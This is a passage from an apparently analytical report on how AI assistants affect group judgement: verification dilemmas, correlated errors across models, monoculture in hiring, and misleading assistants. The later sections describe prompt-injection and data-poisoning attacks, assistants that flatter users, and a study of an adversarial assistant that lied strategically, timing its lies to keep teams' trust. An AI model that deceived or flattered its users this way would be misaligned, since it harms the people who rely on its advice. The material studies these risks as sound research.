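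The evidence on shared mental models is weaker. In a survey after the puzzle, agreement about strategy differed between the four conditions, but the reported statistics are inconsistent. Riedl and colleagues give an F of 5.5 with a p-value of 0.041. With 3 and 65 degrees of freedom, that F gives a p-value of about 0.002. Their test also treats the 69 participants as independent, although teammates influence each other and there were only five teams in each condition. Every team had an assistant, so the survey can't show whether having one helps or harms a shared mental model.

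### Talking first and consulting the AI together

If private consultation causes the trouble, people could talk to each other first and then use the AI together. Farach and colleagues at Microsoft tested a version of this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, working in 194 pairs. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Everyone had access to Microsoft's assistant, Copilot.

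Half the pairs could work however they liked. The others had to meet on a video call, discuss the plan aloud, and then ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript. The pairs that followed their own methods did better:

| | Own methods | Required protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs assigned | 97 | 97 |
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 | 71 |
| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length in words | 740 | 454 |

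The protocol may not explain all of the five-point gap. All the pairs with the protocol worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning, so tiredness may account for some of the difference. An AI model marked the plans and tended to give longer ones higher marks. When Farach and colleagues adjusted for length, the gap shrank to 3.3 points. Human markers ranked a sample of the plans in a similar order, so the gap is probably not just a result of the automated marking.

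Many participants also failed to carry out the protocol. Of the 165 in that group who reported what they had done, 77 never met their partner on a call, 51 met but used Copilot separately, and only 37 used it together as instructed. Pairs that followed the instructions averaged 12.5 points, compared with 12.3 for pairs that never met. The comparison is only suggestive because people were not assigned to these subgroups at random, but it gives little reason to think that drafting together lowered the scores. Lost time, technical trouble or the afternoon session could have done so.

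The experiment was also a hard test for the idea that talking helps people pool what they know. Farach and colleagues tried to pair people from the same area of the business, who probably had less to teach each other than the technical and commercial staff in the Procter & Gamble workshop. They expect a structured protocol to help mainly when partners have complementary information and the technology is reliable. They did not measure whether partners learned each other's strengths. A 30-minute task shows the drawbacks of meeting, but any benefit from knowing a colleague better might appear only on the next project.

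### Assistants that question colleagues

Some assistants consult the user's colleagues. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one user but came to involve other people. They identified 118 distinct risks, of which 94 had empirical evidence in the original studies and 24 were supported only by argument. These counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study, so they don't measure how often things go wrong.

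The coordination problems in Chen and colleagues' review include assistants that leave out relevant people, ask questions that are too specific, or stop before they have what they need. Chen and colleagues cite a single study for these failures, and their description matches an experiment in *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025). The task in that experiment depends on knowing who knows what.

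Jhamtani and colleagues created fictitious organisations of 2 to 20 people and divided the information needed to answer 500 questions among the members. An AI agent had to answer each question on behalf of one employee. It could read that employee's documents, search short descriptions of what the others probably knew, and send them messages. Another language model played the other employees. The descriptions were sometimes vague, and in 22 per cent of cases the agent had to go through someone who didn't have the information but knew who did.

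The best agent scored 54.8 out of 100. One that sent the original question to everybody scored 34.6, so choosing whom to ask and what to ask them helped. On questions that required a referral from one colleague to another, the best agent's score fell to 38. That agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken, so these scores are a poor guide to current assistants, and the kinds of mistake are more informative.

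The researchers examined 40 of the best agent's imperfect answers. In 30 per cent, the agent had not contacted all the relevant people and gave a wrong answer. In another 20 per cent, it had also left people out but told the user that it couldn't get all the information. The first kind of failure is more dangerous because the user has no sign that anything is missing. In 25 per cent, the agent had worded its question badly or too narrowly, so a colleague who had the information concluded that they didn't have it. For example, someone with a table of "departmental spending" might truthfully answer no when asked for "the 2024 engineering budget".

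The work also shifts from the person with the question to the people who answer it. Jhamtani and colleagues warn that too many requests from AI could overwhelm coworkers, although they did not measure how much working time the requests would take. Suppose ten employees each have an assistant that handles ten questions a day and sends each one to two coworkers. Each employee then receives an average of 20 requests a day and, at two minutes per request, spends 40 minutes answering other people's assistants. Employees see how much time their own assistant saves them, but not how much of their coworkers' time it takes up.

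Visible provenance, a label showing where each piece of information came from, would help with some of these problems. If the label on the warning about school mornings names Tomas, Ana learns that he knows about them and can ask him a follow-up question. She can also see when everything came from the model and nobody was consulted, or when someone who should be among the sources is missing.

However, the labels have to be correct. Chen and colleagues describe assistants that attribute one person's statements to another or merge several people's views. They suggest keeping each contribution linked to its author when an assistant summarises, stores or later uses it, but note that this means retaining more information about identifiable people. People may also be less candid, for example by expressing fewer doubts, if they know their names will be attached to what they say. In one kind of shared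 account that the review covers, users left out sensitive details or deleted their histories because others might read them.

### Why an output can go unchecked

Even when everyone can see where an answer came from, somebody still has to verify it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes a range of strategies for using AI, from accepting a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasoning to accepting whatever the AI produces unless an error is obvious. In Hila's model, people move between strategies according to how much they trust the AI, which errors they notice, and how much effort checking takes.

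This can trap someone who mainly wants to produce a lot of work. She checks little, so she notices few errors, so her trust stays high and she keeps checking little. Hila calls this "throughput lock-in". It can happen to sensible people, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, and telling them apart takes work. These patterns are theoretical predictions, and Hila presents no data on how many people follow them.

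Hila argues that delegation can suit each individual but lower everyone's standards of evidence across a group, resulting in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone contributed. For example, suppose that ten people share a database, that checking an AI-written entry takes two hours, and that an unchecked entry wastes an average of one hour of each person's time. A check would save the group ten hours, but the checker would spend two hours to save herself one, so nobody checks if everyone considers only their own time.

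If the average loss from an unchecked output is 10 for each person instead of 1, a member would rather lose 2 by checking than let the output go unchecked. But she would prefer that somebody else check. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose n members have the same costs, and each decides whether to check without knowing what the others will do. A single check by any member catches any error. The loss of 10 is an average over all unchecked outputs, most of which may be fine. For instance, one output in ten might contain an error that causes each member a loss of 100. Members know all this, and each tries to minimize their own average cost.

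In some stable outcomes, one particular member always checks and the rest never do. But if nothing singles anyone out and the members can't talk, it is natural to look for a stable outcome in which they all behave alike. They can't all be certain to check, because any one of them could save 2 by stopping. They can't all refuse either, because any one of them could lose 2 instead of 10 by checking. So each must check with some probability between 0 and 1. This is a mixed equilibrium, in which nobody can lower their own expected loss by choosing a different probability.

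Let q be the probability that a given member does not check. Someone who checks pays 2. Someone who doesn't check loses 10 if none of the other n − 1 members checks, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. A member will leave the decision to chance only if both options cost the same on average:

10 · qⁿ⁻¹ = 2, so q = 0.2^(1/(n − 1)).

The probability that nobody at all checks is then

qⁿ = 0.2^(n/(n − 1)).

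With two members, the probability is 0.2², or 4 per cent. As the group grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the probability approaches 20 per cent, the ratio of the cost of checking to the loss.

| Members | Chance that a given member checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding people therefore makes the output less safe, because each of them relies more on the others. The group also wastes effort. It averages about 1.6 checks per output whatever its size, but two or three people check some outputs while nobody checks others. Each member's average loss is exactly 2, the same as if they had no colleagues and checked everything themselves. Ten members together lose 20 per output, when a single check would have reduced the total to 2.

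Real teams differ from this model. Some people check everything out of conscientiousness, and some have a manager who will blame them if they don't. The percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't predictions for a particular office. The assumption that members can't see what the others have done is especially important. If they decide in turn and each can see whether anyone has checked yet, the last person will check whenever nobody else has, because 2 is less than 10. The output is then always checked, although the last person gets all the work. A visible record of who checked what is thus useful for the same reason as other kinds of provenance, provided that people only mark things as checked if they have looked at them.

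### Assigning the checks

The simplest solution is to name a checker. In the volunteer's dilemma, this needs little enforcement. If the committee announces that Ana will check Monday's forecast, the others have no reason to duplicate her work, and Ana knows that she would lose 2 by checking but an average of 10 by skipping the check. If ten members take turns, each loses an average of 0.2 per output instead of 2.

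In the database example, announcing who will check isn't enough, because the named checker would still give up 2 to save herself 1. The group has to reward the work, inspect it or treat it as a duty. Hila likewise looks to shared norms and institutional rules to prevent the collective problem. To know whether an announcement is enough, the team's manager has to ask whether an error would hurt the checker enough that she would do the work anyway. The checker also has to be a person because, as Lou and colleagues point out, an AI teammate can't be fully responsible for decisions.

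Checks are rarely perfect. Suppose that each one catches 80 per cent of errors. With one assigned checker, 20 per cent get through, and each of the ten members still loses 2 on average. If a second person checks independently, only 4 per cent get through and the average loss falls to 0.4. The second check takes effort worth 2 and saves the group 16, but it saves the second checker only 1.6, so she is worse off for doing it. A team can therefore have a volunteer's dilemma over the first check and a prisoner's dilemma over the second. People may do the first willingly but neglect the second unless somebody insists on it. The 4 per cent figure assumes that the two checkers' mistakes are independent, which is less likely if both consult the same model.

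The group also has to choose the right checker. Hila notes that the effort needed to verify an answer depends on how well the person knows the subject and understands AI. Tomas might check a claim about bus routes in five minutes, while Ana would need an hour and could still miss the problem with school mornings. Taking turns spreads the work fairly but sometimes gives it to the wrong person. To avoid this, the committee has to know that Tomas is the one to ask, and it may never learn that if members take their questions about buses to a chatbot. If Tomas does every such check, though, he will have to take time from his other work.

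## When everyone consults the same models

When people rely on the same AI model, a second checker is less useful. This reliance also affects estimates and votes. Shared advice can improve every member's answer while making the group's combined answer worse.

### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose that n people estimate a number whose true value is T. Person i guesses xᵢ, and the average guess is x̄. The diversity prediction theorem states that

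(x̄ − T)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − T)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

The crowd's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses, which measures the crowd's diversity. To prove it, write each xᵢ − T as (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − T), square it and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average add up to zero.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Tomas are estimating how many delivery vans enter the shopping street each day. The true number is 100. They guess 80, 90 and 130. An AI assistant then gives each of them an estimate of 110, and each moves their guess halfway towards it.

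| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 80, 90, 130 | 95, 100, 120 |
| Average guess | 100 | 105 |
| Members' average squared error | 467 | 142 |
| Variance of the guesses | 467 | 117 |
| Group's squared error | 0 | 25 |

All three estimates are now closer to the truth, but their average is further from it. Each person had good reason to listen to the assistant, since it was off by 10 and their own estimates were off by an average of 20. But the average of the group's original estimates was already closer to the truth than the assistant's estimate.

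The group did worse because everyone moved towards the same wrong number. The loss of diversity alone would not have done the damage. If the three had moved halfway towards their own average of 100, the variance would have fallen just as much and the group would still have been exactly right. A group also cannot improve its average by adding random scatter to the guesses, because that tends to raise the members' errors as much as the variance.

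If everyone moves a fraction w of the way towards the AI's answer, the group's new error is (1 − w) times its old error plus w times the AI's error. The group therefore always improves when the AI is closer to the truth than the group's average was. If the three had guessed 60, 70 and 110, averaging 80, the same advice would have moved their average to 95 and cut the squared error from 400 to 25. The group can gain even from an AI that is further from the truth than its own average, if the two err in opposite directions. For example, if the true value is 100, the group's average is 90 and the AI's answer is 115, moving halfway brings the average to 102.5 and reduces the error from 10 to 2.5.

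### When people see each other's guesses

Influence among people has similar effects, and researchers have studied it for longer. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, including one about the population density of Switzerland. The students answered each question five times and earned money for coming close. Between rounds they saw the group's average guess on two of the questions, everyone's guesses on another two, and nothing on the remaining two.

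Some guesses were so large that the average first guess for the population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore averaged the logarithms of the guesses, which gave a much closer 132. On this scale, seeing other people's guesses sharply reduced the variance and barely changed the crowd's error, which if anything fell slightly. By the theorem, the students' individual errors must have shrunk on average.

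The spread of the crowd's guesses became a less reliable guide to its uncertainty. As the guesses converged, the truth ended up nearer the edge of their range, and sometimes outside it. The students also became more confident, although the crowd was no more accurate. A city council that took their agreement as a sign of knowledge would have been misled.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) describes the same experiment as having increased the crowd's error, which does not match the original report. The paper's simulation of 100 people is more helpful, and shows that influence can help or harm depending on where the crowd starts. A few huge guesses pull the ordinary average above what most people think, so most people raise their guesses when they move towards it. This helps a crowd that started well below the truth and hurts one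 that started above it.

Experiments with people have also had mixed results. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that influence reliably improved a crowd's judgement in networks where nobody was at the centre. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with influence spread evenly when their first guesses followed a bell curve, but did better with some members having more influence than others when those guesses had a long tail of very high values.

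An AI system that everyone consults is like a very influential group member. In the model that Almaatouq and colleagues use, the group's answer is a weighted mix of one central person's guess and everyone's average, which is also how the committee's guess for the vans worked. Their central person is a random member of the crowd, but an AI system may be much better or worse than that. One model can also be the central member of thousands of groups at once. In all of these experiments, the influence came from other people, so applying the results to AI is an extrapolation.

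### Similar ideas

A group looking for ideas needs one very good suggestion more than a high average. Suppose each of ten people has a 10 per cent chance of thinking of the best layout for the street. If they think independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them finds it. If all ten instead submit the same suggestion from an assistant that has a 20 per cent chance of finding it, each person's chance doubles but the group's falls to 20 per cent.

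Asking different assistants may not restore the variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wenger and Kenett that found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's answers do. How much this narrows users' ideas depends on how much they change the models' answers. In the Procter & Gamble workshop, AI erased the difference between technical and commercial staff's ideas. This suggests some narrowing, but individuals can still disagree when the difference between groups disappears. The assistant may help a company that wants one sound proposal from each employee, even if it hurts a company that wants an unusual one.

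### How many independent judges is a crowd worth?

Correlated errors are mistakes that members tend to make together, so that combining their answers doesn't cancel them. Suppose that n people's errors all have variance σ², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together). The variance of the group's average error is then

(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

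For m independent people it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, 100 people count as 4.8 independent people. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number of people, m, can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. One person posing as 100 participants counts as one, however different the accounts look, because the correlation between the accounts is 1.

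A little shared advice can produce a correlation of 0.2 between people's errors. Suppose that 100 people make independent errors, that an AI system is about as accurate as one of them, and that each person moves a third of the way towards its answer. Each person's error is now two-thirds their own and one-third the AI's. The shared part contributes (1/3)² = 1/9 to the variance and the personal part (2/3)² = 4/9, so the correlation is 1/9 divided by 5/9, or 0.2. Although each person is now more accurate, the average of their 100 answers has gone from being as accurate as 100 independent answers to being about as accurate as nine of them, or as five independent answers of the new individual accuracy.

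The formula describes only how much random error averaging removes. It doesn't account for a bias that is the same on every question, or for how good the judges are. Ten independent people who know nothing about bridges count as ten judges, but an engineer should still trust one good colleague over all of them.

### Shared mistakes across different models

If models from different companies made unrelated mistakes, people could avoid the problem by using different models. Kim and colleagues tested whether the mistakes are related, using models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33 per cent of the time. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, but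 also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models would agree on them more often than random picking predicts, even if their errors were otherwise independent. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Pairs among their 38 models still agreed on wrong answers more often than these estimates would predict by chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, but this was an exploratory test on only 46 questions.

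Other researchers have calculated the effective number for panels of models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. They compared leading commercial models with smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops.

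| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The rows cover different tasks, so they don't rank the panels, but in each one the effective number of judges is far below the actual number. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02 per cent of such questions. Kohli also estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 judges on tasks of this kind, roughly twice as many as the models. That comparison favours people, because the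 "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake most people make would be counted as correct.

Faulty answer keys could also inflate the correlation among the best models. Suppose that judges are right 95 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, but 3 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong. The judges will usually all disagree with the key on those questions. They will appear to be right about 92 per cent of the time, the same as the three leading models in the table, and their errors will have a correlation of about 0.33 even though their actual mistakes are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 per cent of the key hardly affected their estimate for the open-weight panel, but those judges were wrong so often that a few faulty answers would matter less. The true correlation for the leading models may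 therefore be lower than 0.56, although it would take a fairly bad key to explain all of it.

### Does using several models help?

Suppose that each of the five reviewers at the public agency follows a different model, and that the models' errors have the correlation Kohli measured. The reviewers would then be equivalent to about two independent judges, compared with one if they all followed the same model.

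Models from different companies still make correlated errors. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so a new family added more than a new prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. The problem also affects audits of one model by another, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge about their meta-analysis.

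Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models, including three versions of Google's Gemini, with five open-weight ones. The effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 on a set of 400 comparisons. But independence is only useful if the added judges are reasonably accurate:

| | General set (400 comparisons) | Safety set (300 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
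| Average accuracy of GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 71% |
| Average accuracy of the open-weight models | 66% | 65% |
| Majority of GPT, Claude and Grok | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Majority of all eleven models | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The larger panel did better where the open-weight models were nearly as accurate as the leading ones, and worse where they were much less accurate. The differences amount to only seven and ten comparisons, so they could be chance, but they go in the expected direction. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The one in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any single judge in it, though Kohli's panel did about as well as its best single model or worse.

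Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose models that make different mistakes. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better a compression program did when it compressed two models' answers together, since patterns shared by both sets help to compress them. The pairs with the least in common by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most. Differences in the answers' meaning had no clear link with shared errors on their own. The association with compression is modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and meaning), so the measure could help an agency draw up a shortlist but not certify that two models are independent. A more direct test would be to run the candidates on a few hundred questions that the agency's staff have already answered and see which mistakes coincide.

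People's first answers may be a better source of independence than another model. If the committee's members record their guesses before asking the AI, they can count it as a fourth member. Averaging their guesses of 80, 90 and 130 with the AI's 110 gives 102.5, for a squared error of about 6, compared with 25 when everyone moved halfway to the AI's answer. The members can give the AI more weight if past results show that it is more accurate than the committee's average. But if they each privately blend its answer with their own, nobody can tell how much weight it has had.

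### Algorithmic monoculture

When many organisations use the same model, their shared mistakes can add up even if the organisations never combine their answers. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for a failure in which AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

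Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If they all used the same model for the same job, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm picked one of the available models at random, about 20 per cent still got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and 20 careful human recruiters would have rejected them too, so the 20 per cent doesn't measure unfair exclusion.

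Monoculture also does not necessarily hurt applicants as a group. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that firms hire about as many people whether or not they use the same algorithm, and that applicants whom a shared algorithm favours get more offers to choose from. Applicants whom every firm rejects for the same mistaken reason do not benefit.

Firms can lose as well, and Kim and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) on this point. Suppose two firms take turns hiring one person each from two good applicants and one weak one. Each firm's own recruiters rank the weak applicant first 5 per cent of the time and second 30 per cent of the time. A program is slightly more accurate, with 4 and 26 per cent. If both firms use the program, they hire its top two, so one of them gets the weak applicant 30 per cent of the time. If both use their own recruiters, who make mistakes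 independently, this happens only 24 per cent of the time, because the second firm gets a fresh opinion on the remaining applicants. Even if the first firm keeps the program, the second can cut its own risk from 26 to 19 per cent by using its own recruiters, although they are less accurate.

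## When the assistant misleads its own group

The firms that shared a hiring program made the same mistakes without anyone planning them. An assistant can also push a group in a particular direction, or give wrong answers when the group is least likely to notice.

### Where misleading advice comes from

Suppose the transport committee's assistant says that closing the shopping street would cut trade by a fifth, and the figure is false. The remedy depends on how the false figure got into the assistant's answer, but the members can't tell that from the answer alone.

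When an assistant misleads its group, an outsider may have compromised the system. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes attackers who plant instructions for the model, poison the data it learns from, or rewrite its text on the way to the user's screen. Testing the model will not reveal the last kind of attack, because the text is changed after the model produces it.

The operator may also have its own interest. A company that runs the assistant and owns car parks could tell it to dwell on lost trade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points to a less visible version, in which suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for. That could give one side of a debate an advantage even if both sides had the same access to AI.

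An assistant may also mislead its group without anyone intending harm. A shopkeeper who sounds worried about trade may get an answer that confirms his worries, just as the flattering assistant told all five committee members that they were right. Better security would help against the outsider, and disclosure and independent testing would help against the company, but none of these would stop a model from flattering its users.

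### Twenty-five teams and a lying assistant

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested a hostile assistant on 75 university students in 25 teams of three. Each team played 25 rounds of trivia. In each round, the players chose a difficulty level and answered the question individually. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then learned the correct answer. The game therefore rewarded teams for knowing whom to believe, which is the purpose of transactive memory.

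The assistant was right 75 per cent of the time for the first ten rounds. It was adversarial for the last fifteen, but the players didn't know this. In each of those rounds it either told the truth or lied. When the most accurate player so far was wrong, the assistant's lies backed that player's answer, so a false answer often had the support of someone the team had reason to respect.

The assistant decided when to lie by using a model of how players would divide their influence. Twelve teams faced a version that adapted an existing theory in which trust rises with each success people observe and falls with each failure. Another 13 faced a version that used a small neural network trained on data from earlier play. Both versions planned ahead, since a lie that people notice makes later lies less effective.

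Teams scored lower under both attacks. The drop was statistically significant for the data-driven attack (p < 0.01) but not for the simpler one (p = 0.12), though with only 12 teams, this doesn't show that the simpler attack was harmless. The data-driven attack did significantly more damage than the simpler one (p < 0.05).

Under the data-driven attack, teams grew suspicious of the assistant and gave its answers steadily fewer points (p < 0.001 for the trend), but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late, after significant harm. The teams also did not learn to trust their best player or distrust their worst.

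One possible reason is that the assistant damaged the best player's reputation by agreeing with that player's mistakes. Another is that the players were too similar in skill for anyone to see who was best. Suppose one player is right 50 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. Over 25 rounds, the better player will lead by 2.5 correct answers on average, but luck typically shifts the gap by about 3.5 in either direction.

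The players had recorded their own answers before seeing the assistant's, and they learned the correct answer after every round. These precautions did not prevent the harm, but they may have reduced it. No team played without them, so their effect can't be measured.

The main limit on applying the result elsewhere is that the attack depends on immediate feedback. The attacker needs to know who was right to predict whom the players will trust, and Musaffar and colleagues think this makes their attack largely ineffective in the real world. A committee may wait a year to learn whether a street closure hurt trade, and may never be sure. But the players also needed feedback to become suspicious, so a committee without it could be slower to notice a cruder attack. The games were also short, and trivia questions have clear answers, unlike many real decisions.

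Musaffar and colleagues also gave language models the players' answers, past results and chat logs, and asked them to divide the influence instead. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams overall, but the attacks significantly reduced every model's score. These models are now old, so the test is weak evidence about whether a current model could divide influence reliably.

### How much does a lie cost?

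Suppose that each of the three players gives 0.4 of their influence to the assistant, 0.3 to the best player, and 0.15 to each of the other two players. Only the best player answers this question correctly. The score per person is the share of influence that goes to correct answers, so it is 0.3. Without the assistant, the players' shares grow proportionally to total 1, and the score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

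| Assistant | Score per person |
|---|---|
| Lies | 0.3 |
| Is absent | 0.5 |
| Tells the truth | 0.7 |

Replacing a truthful assistant with a lying one lowers the group's performance by 0.4. Only half of that drop is harm relative to having no assistant, and the rest is the loss of good advice.

The experiment compared the adversarial rounds with rounds in which the assistant was usually helpful. No team played without an assistant, so the results don't show whether the attacked teams would have been better off without one. In the example, an assistant that is right 75 per cent of the time gives an average score of 0.6. If it starts lying half the time, the score falls to 0.5, but the team is still no worse off than it would be without the assistant.

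More generally, let a be the assistant's share of influence and b the share that goes to players who are right. An assistant that tells the truth with probability q gives an average score of b + qa, compared with b/(1 − a) without it. It helps when

q > b/(1 − a).

An assistant is worth having if its chance of being right is higher than the share of the group that would be right without it, counting members in proportion to their influence. Here that share is 50 per cent.

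As long as the players' trust doesn't change, each lie leaves the team 0.4 worse off than the truth would, in any round. Timing helps the attacker only by preserving its influence. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, call the loss of trust after visible errors a self-limiting feedback loop. In their simulations of one person working with an AI, more frequent attacks were not always more effective. Making errors easier to see should therefore limit the damage, although an attacker that lies rarely may still succeed.

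Distrusting a lying assistant doesn't help much if the team can't tell which player is best, and these teams failed to identify theirs. Suppose a team stops giving the assistant any weight. If the players then weight one another equally, they score 0.33, barely more than the 0.3 they scored while believing the assistant. They score 0.5 if they keep their earlier relative weights, and 1 if they give all the weight to the best player.

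The same arithmetic applies to flattery. Suppose each player has a private assistant that always agrees with them. The best player now gives 0.7 to the right answer, counting the assistant's share, and the other two still give it 0.3 each. The average is 0.43, compared with 0.5 without assistants. The assistants have made all three players more confident, including the two who should have deferred to the best player.

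### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

The assistant in the trivia game gave only answers, but a chatbot can also explain why its answer is right. Fan and colleagues tested whether people notice when the explanation supports a false answer. They gave 205 people 40 questions each, and every question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and thirty were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

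The explanation was the reason about 65 per cent of the time. In those cases, people trusted wrong answers (4.53) almost as much as right ones (4.59). The paper's abstract reports nearly identical trust without limiting the finding to these cases, but across all questions people trusted wrong answers about 0.4 points less.

Participants who relied on their own knowledge gave right answers a trust rating of 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. Compared with participants who relied on the explanation, they trusted right answers more and wrong answers about as much. This comparison is only suggestive because participants chose their own reasons for each rating.

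On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers less than right ones (3.69 and 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers more, by 0.2 points. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and biology (5.10 and 4.76), but much less than right ones in mathematics, history and law. The trivia players likewise gave the assistant more influence on harder questions. Groups are most likely to ask for help with hard questions, where they are also least able to judge the answer.

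Users generally trusted explanations that sounded like a neutral expert more than ones that praised them. Watching for obvious flattery is therefore a weak defence. However, the experiment only tested praise attached to a factual answer. It didn't test what happens when an assistant agrees with something the user already believes, as with the worried shopkeeper.

The study is better evidence that people struggle to spot wrong answers than that an attacker can make those answers more convincing. The right and wrong answers came with the same kinds of explanation, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a manipulative explanation. Participants also rated their trust without making a decision and had no colleagues to consult.

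### Drone operators and false cues

Two studies of drone operators look at what happens when several people get the same wrong advice. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, had 17 people look for targets in a virtual landscape. A coloured marker showed an AI's verdict on each object, and the researchers warned participants that the AI was imperfect. Each person worked alone, and the researchers later combined their answers into simulated teams, including all 24,310 possible teams of eight.

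In poor light, the majority of an eight-person team was right 99 per cent of the time when the AI's cue was correct, but only 42.6 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Pairs did slightly better with wrong cues, at 46.5 per cent. Adding voters lowered accuracy because the average individual was right only 43.5 per cent of the time, which is below chance. Yet the best individual in each team of eight averaged 82.6 per cent. The majority had outvoted someone who could largely resist the false cues, although the researchers identified that person only in hindsight.

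This is closer to ordinary AI error, although Baker and colleagues call it deception. The team's overall accuracy of 89 per cent implies that the cue was wrong on roughly one trial in six, and unlike the trivia assistant, the AI did not choose when to mislead. Team members also never talked to one another. Discussion might have let the best operator persuade the rest, or it might have spread the mistake further.

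The researchers tested whether brain activity could reveal what operators had seen before the false cue changed their answers. Combining the signals from eight people gave 68.3 per cent accuracy when the cues were wrong. This figure may be too high, because the researchers seem to have tested each person's classifier on all of that person's trials, including some used to train it. The method is also unlikely to suit most committees, because members would have to wear electrodes.

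*The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, a follow-up by Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), suggests that using a slower, more accurate AI is an easier precaution. It compared such an AI with a faster, less accurate one. When the AI's cue was wrong, individuals were right 61 per cent of the time with the slow AI and 50 per cent with the fast one. Simulated teams of eight were right 100 per cent of the time with the slow AI and 74 per cent with the fast one.

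An ordinary majority vote among eight independent people who are each right 61 per cent of the time would be right about 73 per cent of the time, so it does not explain the perfect score. The teams' vote gave more weight to faster answers. With a slow AI, the fastest answers probably came from people who had decided before the cue could sway them. That would support holding back the AI's verdict until people have formed a view. But the AI's speed and accuracy changed together, so it is unclear which one mattered. An accurate AI may also have given too few wrong cues for a reliable test.

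### AI against expert persuaders

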